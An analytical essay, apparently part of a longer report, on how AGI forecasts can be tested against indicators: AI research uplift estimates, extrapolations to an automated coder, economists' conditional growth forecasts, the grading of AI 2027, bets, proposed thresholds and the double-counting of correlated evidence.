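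Their calculation uses algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. They estimate that efficiency has been tripling every year, but so has research effort, including people and experiments. On these figures, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the pace steady. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore make AI useful enough to double research effort on its own, which is about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

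Cunningham and colleagues compare this with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude models have gained 16 points since then. If uplift rose from nothing to the 4x in the staff survey over that period, AI raised productivity by about 9% per point. Over 4.5 points, that adds only 48% to research effort, short of the 100% needed. On these figures, the feedback loop is real, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

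Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all of AI development improves tenfold a year. If research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. The 9% is also an average, and they think the effect of each point is growing. But they also think the 4x is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure was 2x, AI raised productivity by only about 4% a point, which is below either threshold. The conclusion that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining is more likely right than wrong, but it depends on figures only the companies could supply, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

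Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. AI might improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can grade, such as making code run faster, but slowly at work that requires judgement. These gains could also reach a limit. If a company's software already uses its chips at half their maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. In both cases, productivity inside AI companies would jump without bringing AGI much closer.

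### Extrapolating uplift to the Automated Coder

In August the AI Futures Project used coding uplift to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, alongside the method based on revenue. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Forecasters subtract 1 because an uplift of 1x means that AI provides no help. The time remaining is then

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

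Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the lower result from METR's second trial, as a rough lower bound on uplift. Starting from 1.04x, reaching 20x takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months, which moves the date to April 2030.

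The table gives the number of months to 20x for other starting points and doubling times:

| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Counting the 44 months from the forecast makes the early date look a little less plausible than it should, because the 1.04x figure comes from a trial that began a year before the forecast. If uplift was 1.04x in November 2025 and the trend holds, the 44 months should start then, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2029.

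The doubling time is at least as uncertain as the starting point. Kokotajlo cites Anthropic staff surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. He lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was better than the usual trend would predict, and then to five, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argues that a constant bias in the surveys wouldn't change the doubling time, but that is true only if staff exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor each time. An error of 0.2 hardly matters at 4x but could be most of the measured gain at 1.25x.

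METR's survey shows a slower trend. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, so the uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months. At that rate, uplift would reach 20x in August 2028. But respondents expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of more than 20 months and puts 20x in 2033. The date therefore depends heavily on whether last year's growth continues. Neither date is a forecast of the Automated Coder, because respondents were estimating the value of all their work rather than their coding speed.

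METR's October assessment suggests an earlier date. If AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace of progress by 1.7, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers were about 2.6 times as productive. If, as Kwa assumes, this whole gain came from coding, which used to take half their time, coding uplift must have been about 6.9x. With a doubling time of five months, the Automated Coder would then be only eight months away, in mid-2027. If AI also helped to choose experiments, the same pace could have come from less coding uplift, and the date would be later.

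The figure of 20x is also a guess. The AI Futures Project's full model gives a median of 32x, which adds three or four months to the central forecast. More importantly, the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate. If AI could never do the last tenth of coding work, uplift could not exceed 10x, and the exponential trend would flatten before it reached either figure.

### Who does the measuring

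AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their productivity gains. A high figure may impress investors, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which a high enough figure would cross. Kwa couldn't check the claim that AI was well short of doubling the pace because Anthropic hasn't published its method. In the R&D Automation Index, Claude models graded work done by Claude, which could bias the ratings. Anthropic could test for this cheaply by asking outside engineers to grade a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

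Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This would help most if the evaluators could publish their findings with lighter redactions than those in METR's October assessment. More evaluators would also help, because METR ran the trials, the larger survey and the October assessment, and employs Cotra, Kwa and Cunningham. If people at METR share a mistaken assumption, several of these estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

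The source of a figure should affect how much it changes a forecast. Consider a forecaster who gives AGI within five years a 30% chance. If AGI is that near, they might see an 80% chance that some AI company's staff will report an 8x uplift by the end of 2027, compared with 50% if it isn't. Such a report should raise the forecast only to 41%. If AGI is near, they might also see a 60% chance that independent evaluators will find by the same date that AI has tripled the pace of progress, compared with only 10% if it isn't. That finding should raise the forecast to 72%, and its absence should lower it to 16%.

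The absence of such a finding is weaker evidence if the best models are secret. Cotra points to the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which the leading company releases products only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its strongest AI for its own research. Even without secrecy, figures go out of date quickly when uplift is growing. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months and the public learns of a 2x uplift six months late, the true figure by then is 3.3x, and the Automated Coder is 15 months away instead of 21. Reporting every three months would limit how far outsiders could fall behind.

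## Predictions written down in advance

Publishing economic figures more often would do little to test AGI forecasts if people still decided how to interpret the figures after seeing them. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, but its growth slowed towards the end. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 can cite the ninefold growth, and someone who expects it in 2050 can cite the slowdown, if neither said in advance what growth would count against their forecast.

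An indicator tests a forecast only if the forecaster has said beforehand how likely each reading would be if AGI were near and if it were not. These are the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and people can easily adjust them, even unconsciously, once they know the result. One way to get them in advance is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as what growth will be in 2030 if AI progress is fast and what it will be if progress is slow.

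### What economists expect if AI progress is fast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

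Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers and paralegals and shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Each scenario requires AI to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people. The rapid scenario goes further than AGI, which doesn't require robots. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

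The table shows each group's median forecast of annual American growth:

| Group | Slow, 2025–2029 | Moderate, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

No group's median is close to the 30% associated with transformative AI. Economists also expected 61.5% of adults to be working or looking for work at the start of 2030 in the slow scenario and 59.3% in the rapid one. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 72% of wealth in the slow scenario and 75% in the rapid one.

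Participants also gave ranges for some of their forecasts, which makes it possible to estimate a likelihood ratio. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each economist's range for growth in 2025–2029 and averaged the curves. With all scenarios included, economists gave a 10% chance to average growth above 4.56%. In the rapid scenario the chance was about 28%, judging from the published quartiles. Since the rapid scenario had a 14% chance, the chance of such growth in the other two scenarios must be about

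(10% − 14% × 28%) ÷ 86% ≈ 7%

The likelihood ratio is 28 ÷ 7, or 4. Growth above 4.56% would therefore raise the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 39%. But economists thought there was a 90% chance that growth would be lower, which would reduce the probability only to 11%.

The growth forecasts for the scenarios overlap so much that only exceptionally high growth would show which scenario had occurred. The middle of the economists' pooled forecast for the rapid scenario is 3.4%, but they gave growth slightly more than a one-in-four chance of exceeding that rate even without assuming the rapid scenario. Part of the overlap comes from the dates, since AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the rapid scenario but the growth figures stop in 2029. The dates can't explain all of it, because the overlap is about as large for 2045–2049.

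The other indicators are no better. Learning whether the rapid scenario had come true would reduce the variance of the economists' pooled forecast for 2025–2029 growth by only 5.1% on average. For 2030, the reduction would be 6.1% for the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth, 3.7% for unemployment, 3.2% for labour force participation and 0.1% for median household income. These reductions are small partly because the economists thought the rapid scenario unlikely. If they had given it a 50% chance, the reduction for growth would still be only about 8%.

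Measures more directly tied to AI might better distinguish the slow and rapid scenarios. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 8% of work hours in 2030 in the slow scenario and 24% in the rapid one. They expected AI to use 2.3% and 7.4% of American electricity, respectively. The paper's variance analysis leaves out both measures, so the forecasts for the two scenarios could still overlap a lot, but a threefold difference is much easier to detect than the difference between 2.0% and 3.3% growth.

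Tom Cunningham, now at METR, argued in 2025 that people disagree about future growth mainly because they disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among economists. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance and disagreement about the scenarios themselves for 0.3%. Most of the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. On these figures, growth data would be better evidence of whose economics was right than of how far AI had come. However, two economists may have read the same scenario description and imagined different AI, so some of the 16% could be disagreement about AI.

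An indicator may help show which of two forecasters was right even if it can't show which of two scenarios occurred. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6%, even in the rapid scenario. If AI reached the rapid scenario and unemployment stayed near 6%, Amodei would have been right about the speed of AI, but the economists would have been right about the labour market.

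### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the Chicago survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of a standing group of experts. According to Mogensen and Stockton, its questions include whether companies will report that AI has slowed their hiring. Cotra thinks LEAP may be the most flexible forecasting tool available, because participants explain their reasoning and researchers can later check who was right.

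In February 2026, 231 LEAP experts answered a shorter version of the Chicago survey. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, yet the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both. The two results are consistent because LEAP's economists expected 3.0% growth in the rapid scenario and 2.3% in the slow one, so moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid would raise expected growth by less than 0.1 points. Economists could therefore change their minds about AI a great deal without visibly changing their growth forecasts.

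People who made different conditional forecasts can interpret the same economic data differently. A quarter of LEAP's AI experts expected annual growth of more than 11% in the late 2040s if AI reached the rapid scenario. Growth of 4% under those conditions would surprise them, but it would match the median forecast of LEAP's economists.

LEAP's February forecasts of growth, labour-force participation and wealth are for 2030 and 2050, so nobody can say yet who was closer. The nearest thing to a track record is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

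The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests, while the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. This is a reason to trust experts somewhat more on AI's abilities, but not on employment or growth, which require different expertise.

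### How the AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a story about a fictional company, with predicted dates and quantities that can be checked against reality. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity was changing relative to the scenario, where 100% means on schedule. For example, no AI company was worth more than $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, one reaches $500 billion two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

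Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. They convert this into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar:

new date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the scenario's date) ÷ pace

In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at about the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Other paces give these dates:

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
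|---|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This assumes a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Progress on one of those benchmarks, a programming test called SWE-bench Verified, was among the slowest relative to the predictions. The scenario predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Dropping this prediction would raise the average even if AI progress had not sped up.

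A low measured pace can also result from overestimating the starting point. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet found that AI slowed down experienced developers. The group later concluded that AI's help to researchers in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for early 2025. It still thinks AI became much more helpful during 2025, but in the grade, the correction looks the same as slow progress.

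The choice of prediction matters too. The length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time was growing at 104% of the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the group's original graph, which contained an error. On an *AI 2027* schedule, the group's old model puts this length at about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while its newer model puts it at about a year. A measurement of two months would be far ahead of schedule on the old model and far behind on the newer one.

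Some missed predictions can't be measured as a slower pace. In the story, China consolidates its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power by mid-2026, and the group found no sign of this. If China never does it, moving the story's dates back won't correct the error. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the group accepted a less likely story in exchange for more detail. If a story contains fifteen independent details that are each 80% likely, there is about a 4% chance that all of them happen. One missed detail is therefore weak evidence against the story's main claim.

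The group is also grading itself, so it may judge vague predictions generously. A commenter pointed out that the scenario said companies would update their models "frequently" without saying how often. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that grades a 2024 essay's prediction of AGI by 2027, partly addresses this problem by stating in advance what evidence would change each grade. Readers can then hold the grader to the same standard later.

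### On schedule for revenue, wrong about the ending

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about revenue than about most other things. It predicted that the leading company would have a run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was about $20 billion. It predicted $55 billion for the end of 2026, which Anthropic passed around the middle of the year.

This is weak evidence about whether the story's ending is right, because very different futures can begin the same way. Suppose one company's revenue will keep growing 4.3-fold a year, while another's will level off at $500 billion because its AI never learns to do more than assist programmers. Both could grow from $20 billion to $86 billion in the first year. By the end of the third year, the first company would earn $1.6 trillion a year and the second about $420 billion.

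Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey designed to track something like the *AI 2027* view. Participants predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025, but they also predicted a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, when the actual best was 81%. Anyone who inferred ability from revenue would have wrongly concluded that both were ahead of expectations.

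Investors don't seem to expect the scenario's ending either. In the scenario, a company with a revenue run rate of $55 billion is worth $2.5 trillion, or 45 times its run rate. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its initial public offering, or roughly 19 times its run rate at the end of October. Investors may expect slower growth than in the scenario, or expect shareholders to keep less of the gains.

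### Bets

Both sides of a bet have to agree on terms, such as Yudkowsky's condition that 10% growth must not merely follow a slump. Someone who expects a catastrophe can't collect winnings after it, but the other side can pay first. For example, a sceptic might pay $100 today and get $300 back at the end of 2030 if civilisation is still intact. Ignoring interest, the person who takes the $100 should expect to profit only if they think there is more than a 67% chance that they will never have to repay. Accepting the bet is therefore evidence of a confident forecast, though it could also mean that the person needs the money. Refusing it is much weaker evidence, because even someone who saw an alarming 50% chance of catastrophe by 2030 would expect to lose money by accepting.

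### Thresholds proposed as early evidence

Several people have named a level at which an indicator would be significant. The table omits Cotra because she mostly proposes what to measure, not what level should cause alarm.

| Indicator | Threshold | Proposer | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | 10% in a year | Christiano | About 3% |
| Twelve US economic series | 95th percentile of simulated values | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Two series above it (July 2026) |
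| Leading AI company's run rate | $55 billion by the end of 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | About $81 billion (Anthropic, October) |
| Leading AI company's value | $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | About $1.5 trillion (Anthropic's public offering) |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | About 1.7–1.8x (METR's central estimates for Anthropic, October) |
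| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate | $300 billion in August 2027 | You and Bye | About $131 billion |
| Extra research effort from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 15% | Cunningham and colleagues | About 9% if AI makes staff 4x as productive, 4% if 2x |

Reaching the threshold of 10% growth would mean that AI was already changing the world economy, while reaching the threshold of 15% more research effort per index point would mean only that AI research could keep accelerating by itself.

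The speed-up of AI research is the most informative of the three *AI 2027* thresholds, because the story depends on it directly, but also the hardest to measure. METR's range for Anthropic was so wide that the true speed-up from AI could easily be above or below 1.9x. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves doubted that anyone would be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

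Most of these proposals also lack the probabilities that would make them proper tests. With only a threshold, people know when to pay attention, but not how far to change a forecast when an indicator crosses it or fails to.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Several indicators in the table could cross their thresholds for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an AI investment boom if AGI is within five years and a 45% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that chip sales, cloud revenue and technology share prices each have a 90% chance of rising sharply in a boom and a 10% chance without one, and have no other connection with AGI.

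Each indicator then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. A forecaster who gave AGI within five years a 30% chance, saw all three indicators rise and multiplied the ratios would move to 71%. The correct answer is 46%, because the three together make it almost certain that there is a boom, but the boom itself has a likelihood ratio of only 2. More indicators of the same boom could not raise the forecast above 46%.

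The same problem affects the grading of *AI 2027*. Seven of the fifteen predictions in the February assessment were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Giving every prediction equal weight produced a median pace of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within categories first, which gave 58–66%. With the formula above, a pace of 84% puts full coding automation in spring 2027 and 58% puts it in spring 2028, so how the predictions are grouped changes the forecast date by almost a year.

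In August, Kokotajlo used the pace of *AI 2027* as evidence alongside his extrapolations of coding uplift, revenue and task length, and noticed that it gave a similar date. But the group has also graded the scenario partly on those three measures, so the agreement comes partly from using the same figures twice. He sensibly moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

Track records can mislead in the same way. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the three language-model scores 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios favours the experts by 17 to 1, but this treats the three results as independent. Scores on all three tests rose because language models improved, so the experts may have been right about one thing rather than three.

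Before counting a second indicator as evidence, a forecaster should ask how likely it was given the first. If the forecaster already knows that data-centre spending is high, strong chip sales are almost certain whether or not AGI is near, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. An independent finding that AI had tripled the pace of research would be harder to predict from spending, so it would add more evidence. Surveys such as LEAP could collect these probabilities directly by asking experts to forecast one indicator for each possible value of another.
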